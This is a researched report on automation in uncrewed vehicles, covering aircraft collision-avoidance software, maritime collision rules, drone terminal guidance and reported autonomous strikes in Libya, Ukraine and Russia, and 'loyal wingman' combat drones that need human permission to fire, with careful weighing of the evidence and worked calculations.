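The finished table contains a cost for each combination of state and action. In flight, the computer looks up the current state, interpolating between entries, and picks the action with the lowest cost. Since its sensors are imperfect, it works with a weighted set of states the aircraft might be in, as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains. It averages each action's cost over that set before choosing. If there are several intruders, it finds each action's highest cost across all of them and picks the action for which that cost is lowest.

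Two aircraft with such systems must also avoid turning into each other. The one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a restriction, such as "Do Not Turn Left".

The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes replacing them with 45 neural networks that need about 3 megabytes in total. But the networks only approximate the tables, and nobody had proved that an aircraft using them would never collide, whatever the starting positions.

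### Twenty seconds to avoid a collision

Two jets fly towards each other at the same height, 10 kilometres apart, each at 250 metres per second. They close at 500 metres per second and will meet in 20 seconds. One is a drone whose operator works through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up.

The warning and the command each travel over the satellite link, which takes about half a second in total, not counting delays in computers or ground networks.

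A drone that can descend at the 1,600 feet per minute in Molinari's briefing needs 15 seconds to descend 400 feet, the vertical separation that Katz and colleagues use to illustrate TCAS, even if it reaches that rate instantly. That leaves the operator 20 − 15 − 0.5 = 4.5 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and enter a command, compared with the five seconds TCAS allows a pilot in the cockpit.

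If the operator takes ten seconds to react, the drone has 9.5 seconds left to descend, enough for about 250 feet. With onboard software that starts the descent immediately, it can descend more than 500 feet. Eliminating the satellite delay would add only about 13 feet, so in this example the operator's reaction time matters far more than the satellite delay.

The time an operator has to respond depends on how early the drone detects the other aircraft. At 40 kilometres the operator would have 80 seconds, enough to look at the display and perhaps speak to a controller. People can remain responsible for routine separation and leave only the last seconds to software, roughly as in crewed aviation. On a drone, the software must also be able to manoeuvre without the operator, who cannot act on its recommendations if the link is lost.

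### Test results and the position in 2026

Engineers measure collision avoidance mainly by counting near misses. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The "risk ratio" is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Engineers estimate this ratio by simulating many encounters based on real radar tracks. Earlier modelling of TCAS found that the risk of collision fell by a factor of about eight if one aircraft carried the system, and about 62 if both did and their pilots followed its instructions.

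Those figures are for crewed aircraft and do not carry over to ACAS Xu, whose public flight-test accounts are less detailed. Unmanned Aerial's *Sense-and-Avoid UAS Tests Bring Together Feds, Industry and Academia* describes tests in which crewed aircraft flew planned collision courses around the Firebird, an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The companies said they had gathered the data needed to validate their simulations, but the account gives no success rate. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020) tested an early ACAS Xu display with 16 pilots in a NASA simulation. The study examined the pilots' opinions of the display and could not establish how often the system prevents a collision.

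The American technical standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, is more than five years old. In sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021), an equipment maker predicted that drones with certified equipment would be able to file a flight plan and take off much as crewed aircraft do. Progress towards this has been slow. New FAA standards for detect-and-avoid equipment and air-to-air radar took effect in February 2026. They include a type of radar meant to support ACAS Xu, according to a manufacturer quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*.

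That manufacturer, Reliable Robotics, finished flight tests near airports by April. Sampson (2026), in *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft*, reports that the company's detect-and-avoid system is based on ACAS X. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* says the tests evaluated the system as a source of guidance for remote pilots, and the data will help standards bodies write further rules. Detect-and-avoid technology has standards and is still being tested in 2026, but public evidence does not show it in routine use on the Global Hawk or Triton.

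GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that existing technologies for small civil drones detect other aircraft but generally require the operator to steer away, although some drones have software that does this automatically.

In crewed aviation, the rules already require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance computer (TCAS) when its advice conflicts with a human controller's instruction. Controllers must also stop giving separation instructions once they know a crew is responding to a TCAS advisory. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

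### Rules of the road at sea

An uncrewed ship also follows waypoints and has to avoid traffic, but it must do so as other sailors expect. The 1972 international collision regulations assign each vessel a role. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When their paths cross, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. An overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it passes.

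A program can turn much of this into geometry. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its relative velocity. If neither ship changes course or speed, the time t until they are closest and their distance d at that moment are:

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + tv|

Here r · v is the dot product, which is negative while the ships are approaching. If t is positive and d is too small, there is a risk of collision. The program then uses the bearings and headings to determine whether the ships are meeting, crossing or overtaking. It tests different courses and speeds and rejects those that would break the rules or bring the ships too close.

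If an uncrewed ship is heading north at 15 knots and another ship, three nautical miles east and three miles north of it, is heading west at the same speed, the formulas give a collision in 12 minutes. The uncrewed ship must give way because the other ship is to starboard. If it turns 45 degrees to starboard at once, it passes behind the other ship, and they come no closer than about 1.6 miles.

Twelve minutes is plenty of time for a remote operator to respond, so the argument for automation at sea depends less on reaction time than on the need for a continuous watch. On a voyage of weeks, someone or something has to keep watch even when the control link is down.

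Other parts of the regulations are harder to code. They require action "in ample time" and "good seamanship", which programmers must translate into distances and times. The ship that should hold its course may have to manoeuvre if the other fails to give way, so the program also needs a threshold for when to do so. Priority also depends on what each vessel is doing. A power-driven ship must normally keep clear of one that is fishing or cannot steer, so its sensing system must recognise lights, shapes or behaviour as well as measure distance.

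The US Navy's long voyages showed that uncrewed ships could cover ocean distances largely under computer control. In 2021 the Pentagon reported that the Nomad, a converted commercial vessel, had travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf of Mexico to California, 98 per cent of it in autonomous mode. The voyage is stronger evidence of endurance than of collision avoidance, because most of the ocean is empty and the 2 per cent not travelled autonomously, about 88 nautical miles, may have included the most crowded water. A better test of collision avoidance would record the number of encounters with other ships and how often a person had to intervene.

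Trials in crowded water have gone less well. During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and verified them with two sources and by comparing the landscape and markings. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the footage the same way.

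Weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so this explanation depends on that one source. If it is right, correctly coded rules of the road would not have been enough, because the command to stop or turn also has to reach the engine and rudder.

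Some of these ships are meant to carry weapons. In September 2021 the Pentagon released video of an SM-6, a long-range missile, launching from a container on the deck of the Ranger, Nomad's sister ship in the same programme. The Navy has generally described its larger uncrewed ships as extra missile magazines for the crewed fleet, with people elsewhere selecting the target and ordering the launch. Under this arrangement, the navigation software can steer the ship but has no authority to fire its missiles. In August 2025 the Navy began seeking proposals for a new family of uncrewed vessels that can carry out strikes, so the division between automated navigation and human control of weapons will matter for more ships.

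### Is target identification a similar problem?

Collision avoidance suits automation because engineers can define failure as a distance, such as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Nearly everyone involved wants to avoid a collision, and radar archives show how aircraft behave near one another, so engineers can simulate millions of encounters, measure the error rate and improve the design. A needless turn usually wastes only a little time and fuel. After a system enters service, it broadcasts each recommendation it makes, so investigators can keep checking its performance.

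Target identification arguably shares some of these features. Software can compare sensor data with labelled images, the sound of a submarine or the signals of a known radar, and testers can count its mistakes. Some military objects are also relatively easy to recognise, such as a missile flying at a warship, which has a speed and path that few civilian objects share. The warship's defenders may have as little time to react as the jets in the example above. People also misidentify objects, so a tested machine might do better than a person at a narrow task.

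Test scores are a weaker guide to performance in use for identification than for collision avoidance. Suppose software correctly classifies 99 per cent of both military and civilian vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, it correctly flags 99 military vehicles and wrongly flags 99 civilian ones, so half of its alarms are false. If half the vehicles were military, only 1 per cent of its alarms would be false. The false alarm rate in collision avoidance also depends on the mix of encounters, but engineers can estimate that mix from months of radar data. A military planner may not know how many civilians will be on a road tomorrow, and an enemy who learns which features the software uses can disguise a vehicle or copy a civilian signal.

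Errors are also harder to define. A system can correctly label a vehicle as a truck without establishing whether the people inside are fighting or surrendering, or whether an attack would harm too many civilians. After a strike, there may be no survivors to answer these questions. ACAS Xu does not need the answers because it has to avoid every aircraft, regardless of who is inside. Cantwell expects that future drones using lethal force would need still more data, including the positions of friendly and enemy forces, sent over a larger number of vulnerable links.

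Recognising a particular type of object under known conditions is similar enough to collision avoidance that engineers can test it in a similar way. Deciding whether the object is a lawful target is a different task, and a low error rate in recognition gives little assurance that a system can do it correctly.

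## Attack drones under jamming in Libya and Ukraine

A Reaper that loses its control link can fly home with its missiles, but a single-use attack drone has no similarly safe fallback. If it turns back or circles until the link returns, the attack fails and the drone is often lost. An enemy with a good jammer can therefore defeat the attack without hitting the drone, which gives armies a strong reason to let onboard software control the last part of an attack. In Ukraine, this software has mostly steered drones towards targets that a person has already picked. There is less evidence of drones picking their own targets, and the evidence for the best-known case, from Libya, is among the weakest.

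### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. An operator can fly it by hand or let machine vision steer it. In the spring of 2020, the forces of Libya's UN-backed government used it and other Turkish equipment as they drove the troops of rival commander Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli.

The claim that Kargu-2s hunted people in Libya without an operator comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's final report to the Security Council, sent with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). Rešlová's teaching case on an ICRC website, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the relevant paragraphs. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by lethal autonomous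 weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The word "or" means that remotely piloted drones may have carried out any particular attack. The paragraphs describe no individual strike, and programming a weapon to attack without a link does not show that it ever did so. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The UN declined to comment, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive.

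Some news coverage went further than the panel. James Vincent's article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reproduces, was one of the more careful accounts, but Vincent still wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drone attacks. In the panel's own text, that phrase appears to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so readers could take it as evidence of deaths when it may be about missile launchers.

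Vincent interviewed two specialists who read the same paragraphs differently. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, thought the panel had heavily implied that software chose the targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that someone could use the Kargu-2 this way but saw no proof that anyone had. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn said outsiders struggle to tell whether software chose the targets because the difference lies in the programming, and a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode.

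STM's statements leave it unclear whether a Kargu-2 attacked a person without supervision. The company's publicity said the drone's onboard machine-learning algorithms could respond to stationary or moving targets, including people. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements can be true if the software recognises and follows an object while an operator still orders the attack. But a manufacturer has a motive to advertise autonomy to customers and to play it down after a scandal. The UN report is weak evidence that a Kargu-2 attacked a person unsupervised, though it is good evidence that the drones were in Libya.

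### Harpy and Harop

Two Israeli loitering munitions show more clearly what a working link adds. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. A crew launches it from the ground towards an area where it can circle for up to nine hours, listening for radar signals. When it picks up a matching signal, it dives at the source. Radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid such weapons, so the Harpy must be able to wait for them to switch back on.

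People choose the area, the time and the kind of signal, and the Harpy then finds an individual radar and dives on it without an operator's approval. Jamming a control link does not stop the attack, because the attack does not depend on one. IAI's website has called the Harpy "an autonomous weapon for all weather". Vincent observed, however, that a definition covering every weapon that attacks combatants without human oversight would also include land mines.

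The Harpy attracted far less alarm than the Kargu-2, partly because it looks for radar signals rather than human shapes. Kallenborn argued that image-recognition software might mistake a child walking down a street for a soldier, but the child would not be carrying a high-powered radar. However, a radar signal does not show who is standing beside the antenna.

The Harop, a later IAI drone derived from the Harpy, sends camera pictures to an operator, who can search the area, choose a target on the screen and order the dive. If a bus pulls up beside the target, the operator can call off the attack and send the drone back to circling. Published descriptions also give the Harop a radar-homing mode like the Harpy's, so knowing that a crew used a Harop is not enough to establish which mode they used.

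An operator can direct the Harop against a much wider range of targets than radars alone and can respond to last-minute changes. But if a jammer cuts the link, the operator loses both the drone's video and the ability to abort the attack. Ukrainian drone crews have faced this problem on a very large scale.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington research institute, explains why so many of them miss.

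The radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres per second crosses the last 300 metres in ten seconds, so the pilot loses control in the final seconds, when aim matters most. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones as well.

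Even a working link can deliver the picture two or three seconds late. A truck driving at 60 kilometres per hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering toward a place the truck has already left.

Terminal guidance is onboard steering over the last stretch of flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it. If the pilot marks the target before the drone enters the jammed zone, the drone can continue the attack after losing the link.

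NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of this kind in a field outside Kyiv. The drone, Lupynis, came from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance system takes over for the last 500 metres. A pilot with the call sign Professor picked out an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash showed the system had locked on, Professor let go of the control stick and the unarmed drone flew itself to the car. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian military units use the drone.

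Combat accounts follow the same sequence. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report, describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team had apparently moved into abandoned warehouses. Two other pilots had already failed with ordinary drones because of jamming. A third, nicknamed Lipa, flew a drone called Bumblebee while a navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera image with a digital map. Lipa locked the target and flipped a switch, and the drone dived. It lost its link completely near the ground, but video from another drone showed that it hit the outer wall. It was unclear whether anyone was hurt.

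In that attack the software tracked a warehouse wall. The belief that Russian soldiers were inside came from earlier reconnaissance and from the people who assigned the mission. The terminal guidance software could not check whether the soldiers were still there, and the crew could not check either after losing the link.

The operator still selects the target and authorises the attack, so American policy would generally treat such a drone as semi-autonomous. But the operator may lose the ability to abort. Bondar writes that Ukrainian operators can override the automatic functions. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, a pilot can make small corrections after locking on, for instance towards a weaker part of a tank. Both the override and these corrections require a working link to the drone.

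Artillery crews have always accepted a similar gap, since they cannot recall a shell. But a tracking drone follows an object wherever it goes, while a shell is fired at a place the crew chose. A truck that was alone when the pilot marked it may drive into a crowded market before the drone strikes. The tracker may also lose the truck behind smoke and pick up a similar one next to it.

### What the hit rates are based on

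The most widely repeated estimates come from Bondar's study: about 10 to 20 per cent of drone attacks succeed without autonomous navigation, and about 70 to 80 per cent succeed with it. She relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and she writes that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers. The figures are informed estimates, some from people who sell drones, and are weaker evidence than a count of flights under known conditions.

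Bondar describes the rise in hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent with terminal guidance as a three- to fourfold improvement, but it is between 3.5 and 8 times. Elsewhere she reports success rates of 10 to 15 per cent for most FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. Terminal guidance would raise the hit rate to between 1.4 and 2.7 times that of the skilled pilots. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting less experienced soldiers fly well, which fits her finding that operators can learn the automatic functions in a day or less.

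Operators told Bondar that current systems hit within a "reasonable" radius, so a "successful" strike does not always destroy the target. The drone will probably hit a tank or trench, but perhaps not where it would do the most damage.

Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news outlet, wrote in the war's fourth year that AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. VGI-9 is supposed to strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour, but that limit, taken from a product description, does not show how often the system succeeds at that speed. The test that NPR watched used one car on an open road, and NPR mentioned no smoke, trees or decoys.

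Still, the direction of the effect is credible. Bondar reports that one or two guided drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. The older figure implies a success rate of about 12 per cent per drone, which matches what her interviewees said about ordinary pilots.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of nearly two million drones of all kinds. A researcher cited by Breaking Defense (2025) estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half of its drone purchases in 2025, but Kyiv had announced no such target. VTC News reported that drones under full human control were still the majority and still caused most of the casualties.

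### A trade between hits and vetoes

This example uses invented numbers to show what an army gains and loses by using a tracker. Suppose the link lasts until impact in 30 per cent of flights, and the pilot hits the target in 80 per cent of those. Then 24 per cent of flights succeed (0.30 × 0.80).

If a tracker can guide the drone to the target, the link has to last only until the pilot chooses one. Suppose the link lasts that long in 80 per cent of flights, and the tracker then holds the target until impact in 70 per cent of those. Then 0.80 × 0.70 = 56 per cent of flights would succeed. The tracker hits less reliably than the pilot, but it would still more than double the number of successes because the link would last long enough in many more flights.

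The tracker's advantage depends on how often jamming cuts the link. In this example, the pilot would do better than the tracker if the link lasted until impact in more than 70 per cent of flights. An army that meets little jamming therefore has a much weaker case for automating the final approach.

Handing control to onboard software can leave a period when nobody can intervene. At 30 metres per second, a drone whose software takes control 1 kilometre from its target flies for 33 seconds before impact, and if the link fails at handover, the operator cannot call off the attack during that time. A person on foot can walk nearly 50 metres in 33 seconds, enough to leave a house and reach a parked vehicle. Handing over at 500 metres, as the Lupynis does, cuts the gap to about 17 seconds. However, there is pressure to hand over earlier. Bondar reports that the range at which onboard software can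 recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A handover at 2 kilometres would extend the gap to 67 seconds.

In the example, 8,000 of 10,000 flights reach the point where the pilot chooses a target. In 3,000 of these, the link lasts until impact and the operator can still intervene, assuming the system accepts an abort command. In the other 5,000, the link fails before impact and nobody can intervene. If something that would have made the operator stop happens in 1 per cent of those 5,000 flights, 50 are affected, and the tracker completes 35 of them. By comparison, the tracker adds 3,200 hits. How many of the 35 would be unlawful depends on what appeared and whether the crew should have foreseen it.

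### Fibre-optic cable

An army can keep the operator's veto under jamming by using fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin glass cable as they fly. Video and commands travel along the cable as light, so radio jammers do not affect them, and the picture stays clear when the drone drops behind a hill. The operator can watch the target until impact and can still turn the drone away at the last second. Russian forces began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

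Neither the drone nor its controller needs to transmit by radio, so the enemy also has no signal to detect or trace. This approach strengthens the operator's connection to the drone, whereas terminal guidance software is meant to work without that connection.

The cable can snag on trees or break, and its weight reduces the drone's range or the amount of explosive it can carry. Cables are commonly around 10 to 20 kilometres long, though manufacturers offer longer ones. In the example above, a pilot who hits 80 per cent of the time with an intact cable would match the tracker's 56 per cent if the cable lasted to impact in 70 per cent of flights. There seems to be no public count of how often cables last to impact.

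Each fibre-optic drone also still needs its own pilot, and its cable cannot reach a supply road 150 kilometres behind the front. A soldier interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* expected autonomy to let one operator control strikes on several targets at once, which would greatly help an army short of people. The article adds that Russia's drone units prioritise killing Ukrainian drone operators, so launching from farther away would save lives.

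### Ukrainian drones that find their own targets

Reports about such drones are difficult to compare because Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Bondar found that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any unmanned vehicle, or for any with basic automatic navigation or targeting. NPR also calls the Lupynis "autonomous", although a pilot selects its target. Near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukraine carried out its first assault using only ground robots and drones, and people steered all of them remotely. Bondar concluded that AI was helping with parts of an attack but systems did not usually find, select and engage targets by themselves.

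The most specific claim of a fully autonomous attack surfaced in June 2026, when Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told journalists about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian retelling of a New Scientist article, gives the fullest account. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator" setting, in which they were to search a defined part of the front and attack whatever their recognition software found. The operators received no video and could not intervene. Kokhanovskyy said that piloted drones sent to check afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

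If the account is true, people chose an area and the drones chose the targets, as with the Harpy, except that the targets included human beings. The evidence is one man's account and an inspection after the event, with no video of the attack. The inspection could show bodies and wreckage, but not whether one of the soldiers was already wounded or trying to surrender when the drones attacked. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* describes the test as a one-off in which Kokhanovskyy's present company had no part.

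Ukraine has not officially confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would forbid the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units use every day. Главком gives a more plausible version, in which the Defence Ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage and requires a person to identify and confirm the target. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a drone officer who was not involved in the test, said that his unit always keeps an operator in control. But Tom's Hardware reported that officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies.

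The Hornet drone is a less dramatic case but matters more, because Ukraine uses it regularly. In Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as the drones found them. By July, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described a wave of attacks on Russian supply lines.

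Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the Hornet differently in an interview retold in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. He said it stays connected to its operator through Starlink, the satellite internet network. Steep dives sometimes break the connection, and a target lock then guides the drone the rest of the way. According to the article, people still largely control the choice of targets.

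Both descriptions can be correct. The software may search the ground and propose a truck for a person to confirm over Starlink, and it may also attack without confirmation if the connection has failed. Footage shows that Hornets hit vehicles far behind the front, but not whether a person or the software selected them. As of late 2026, several analysts support the claim that the Hornet can recognise and follow targets, but regular attacks without a person's approval remain unconfirmed.

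Ukraine's account of Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 comes close to claiming this. Ukrainian agents had smuggled drones in trucks to positions near Russian air bases, and Kyiv said the drones hit 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said some drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes using AI, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had picked the bases and the type of target in advance, and a bomber parked on a military airfield is much easier to identify than a van on a road. In a summary of Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, assessed that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

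Planning can also keep people involved over very long distances. Ukraine's Lyutyi drones, which attack oil refineries deep inside Russia, fly part of the way automatically along routes that can have more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator told Bondar that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan describing the target and the mission minute by minute. A refinery does not move, so analysts have time to study it. The final approach was still mainly manual when Bondar did her research, although officials would not explain how the operators stayed connected to the drones.

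Manufacturers' plans go further than current practice. The Fourth Law told Bondar that automatic targeting, in which a neural network finds and follows targets, was the third stage of a five-stage plan and was being tested. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR in October 2026 that drones making their own decisions about targets were "not unthinkable" some years in the future. He argued that a country which insisted on human decisions would lose to one whose machines decided in microseconds. That argument is strongest for defence against incoming drones and weaker for attacks on targets such as parked trucks, where a few more seconds seldom change the outcome.

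### Russian drones and recognition errors

Russia has moved in the same direction. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian chronology, dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio link to 19 June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, which Frontliner describes as a strike drone that identifies and selects targets independently. In 2026 Russia added the Geran-4, a machine-vision drone that reportedly detects and strikes targets on its own.

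A captured drone is better evidence than a sales brochure because engineers can examine its camera, computer and sometimes its software to work out what it could do. They usually cannot tell whether a person approved its last target. The V2U is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia has sent drones with automatic target selection into combat, but not of how often the drones used that feature or with what results.

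By December 2026, Rob Lee of the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute had told the BBC that Russia was already using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports his warning that automatic recognition still made many errors. He expected Russia to build more of these weapons in 2027.

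Kyiv's electronic defences block satellite navigation and cut the radio link. In 24 Канал's *Україна дістає російський тил, а Кремль втрачає контроль*, Michael Naki, a Russian opposition journalist, said that a drone that has lost both searches for any target until its fuel runs out. He gave this as the reason for hits on homes, a shopping centre and public transport stops, and accused Russian commanders of knowing about the errors and accepting them. These are a commentator's conclusions, based partly on open-source research and on Lee's analysis. Ordinary navigation errors, damage from air defences or deliberate attacks on civilians could produce similar wreckage.

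If Naki is right, drones are now being programmed to hunt for targets when they lose their link. Unlike a Reaper, a drone programmed this way is most dangerous to bystanders after its operator has lost control. Over a city, where most vehicles are civilian, most of its target detections would probably be false.

An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September 2026 warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might malfunction on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, at least to bring the drone to the right area before it starts searching. Another contributor to the article reported seeing AI select and recognise targets in practically every video of Ukrainian long-range attacks on Russian supply vehicles.

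## Drone wingmen that wait for permission to fire

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), or "loyal wingman", is an uncrewed jet that flies itself alongside crewed fighters and takes tasks from their pilots. Unlike the single-use drones in Ukraine, it is built to return, so it can bring its missiles home if nobody approves an attack. But air forces expect it to fight close to an enemy who will try to jam it.

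The US Air Force is buying two types of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). General Atomics, the maker of the Reaper, builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and the American defence company Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. The "Y" marks a prototype and does not appear in the names of production versions. Australia has the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, built by Boeing's Australian subsidiary. The first American CCAs will be used mainly for air combat, according to *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026).

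CCAs add sensors and missiles to a formation without risking another pilot, and they are cheaper than crewed fighters. An Air Force colonel told reporters in June 2026 that the two American types had met their goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) puts the average F-35A at around $83 million, which implies about $28 million per drone.

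### Flight software and mission software

A CCA needs two kinds of software. The flight software moves the control surfaces, adjusts the engine and keeps the aircraft within its speed and structural load limits. The mission software turns a pilot's order into manoeuvres. If the pilot orders a patrol between two points, the mission software works out the turns, speeds and spacing, and the flight software carries them out. If the mission software commands a turn that would overstress the wings, well-designed flight software limits the turn.

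This split lets engineers change the drone's tactics without proving again that it can fly. It also lets the US Air Force buy the mission software separately from the aircraft. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes government-owned technical standards that let the same software run on both types of aircraft. Six companies may compete to supply it, and three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, started work first. The Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. The software in the eventual fleet may therefore differ from what flew in the 2026 tests, and a good result with one company's software is weak evidence of how another's will perform.

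The fighter also needs new software so its pilot can send orders. On the F-22, engineers put this software in a separate computing module that leaves the fighter's critical systems unchanged, according to La Razón's *Por primera vez, el piloto de un F-22 Raptor controla a un*.

The Air Force must test flight control, tactical autonomy and weapons authorisation (permission to fire) individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone in simulated*.

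### One engagement, step by step

An engagement starts when a pilot assigns a task, such as guarding one side of a formation. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight for the first time. The pilot gave high-level orders, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The test used one drone, and the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres it flew or whose software it used (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

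The drone then moves to where its sensors and missiles can reach the target. An MQ-28 did this before a live shot in December 2025 (Boeing, 2025).

Next, a sensor detects an aircraft, and software builds a "track", a running estimate of where the aircraft is and where it is heading. The sensor does not have to be on the drone. In the Australian test, a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and the data went to all the aircraft taking part.

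A person then decides whether to attack. In Australia, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, made that decision after taking charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. The drone launched its missile after the operator gave permission. A radar-guided missile of this kind can receive updates on the target's position in flight and uses its own radar near the end.

Air forces have shown each of these steps in flight, but mostly in separate tests. There seems to be no public account of a fighter pilot assigning a task to a CCA and then authorising a live shot from the same cockpit. Controlling several CCAs from one fighter is still a plan for the US Air Force, according to Báo Mới's *Phi công F-22 lần đầu điều khiển tiêm kích không người lái* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Australia has done something similar from a larger aircraft. A Boeing executive said in November 2025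 that a Wedgetail had controlled two real MQ-28s and a simulated third, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

### Four missile shots

| Drone and date | Target | How the drone got the target track | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey), 28 or 29 November 2025 | Jet-powered target drone, destroyed | Reportedly from its own radar | Not public |
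| MQ-28A (Australia), 8 December 2025 | Jet-powered target drone, destroyed | From a crewed F/A-18F | An operator aboard an E-7A |
| YFQ-44A (US), July 2026 | Simulated | From outside, apparently | An operator, reportedly on the ground |
| YFQ-42A (US), announced 30 November 2026 | Simulated | Not public | Not public |

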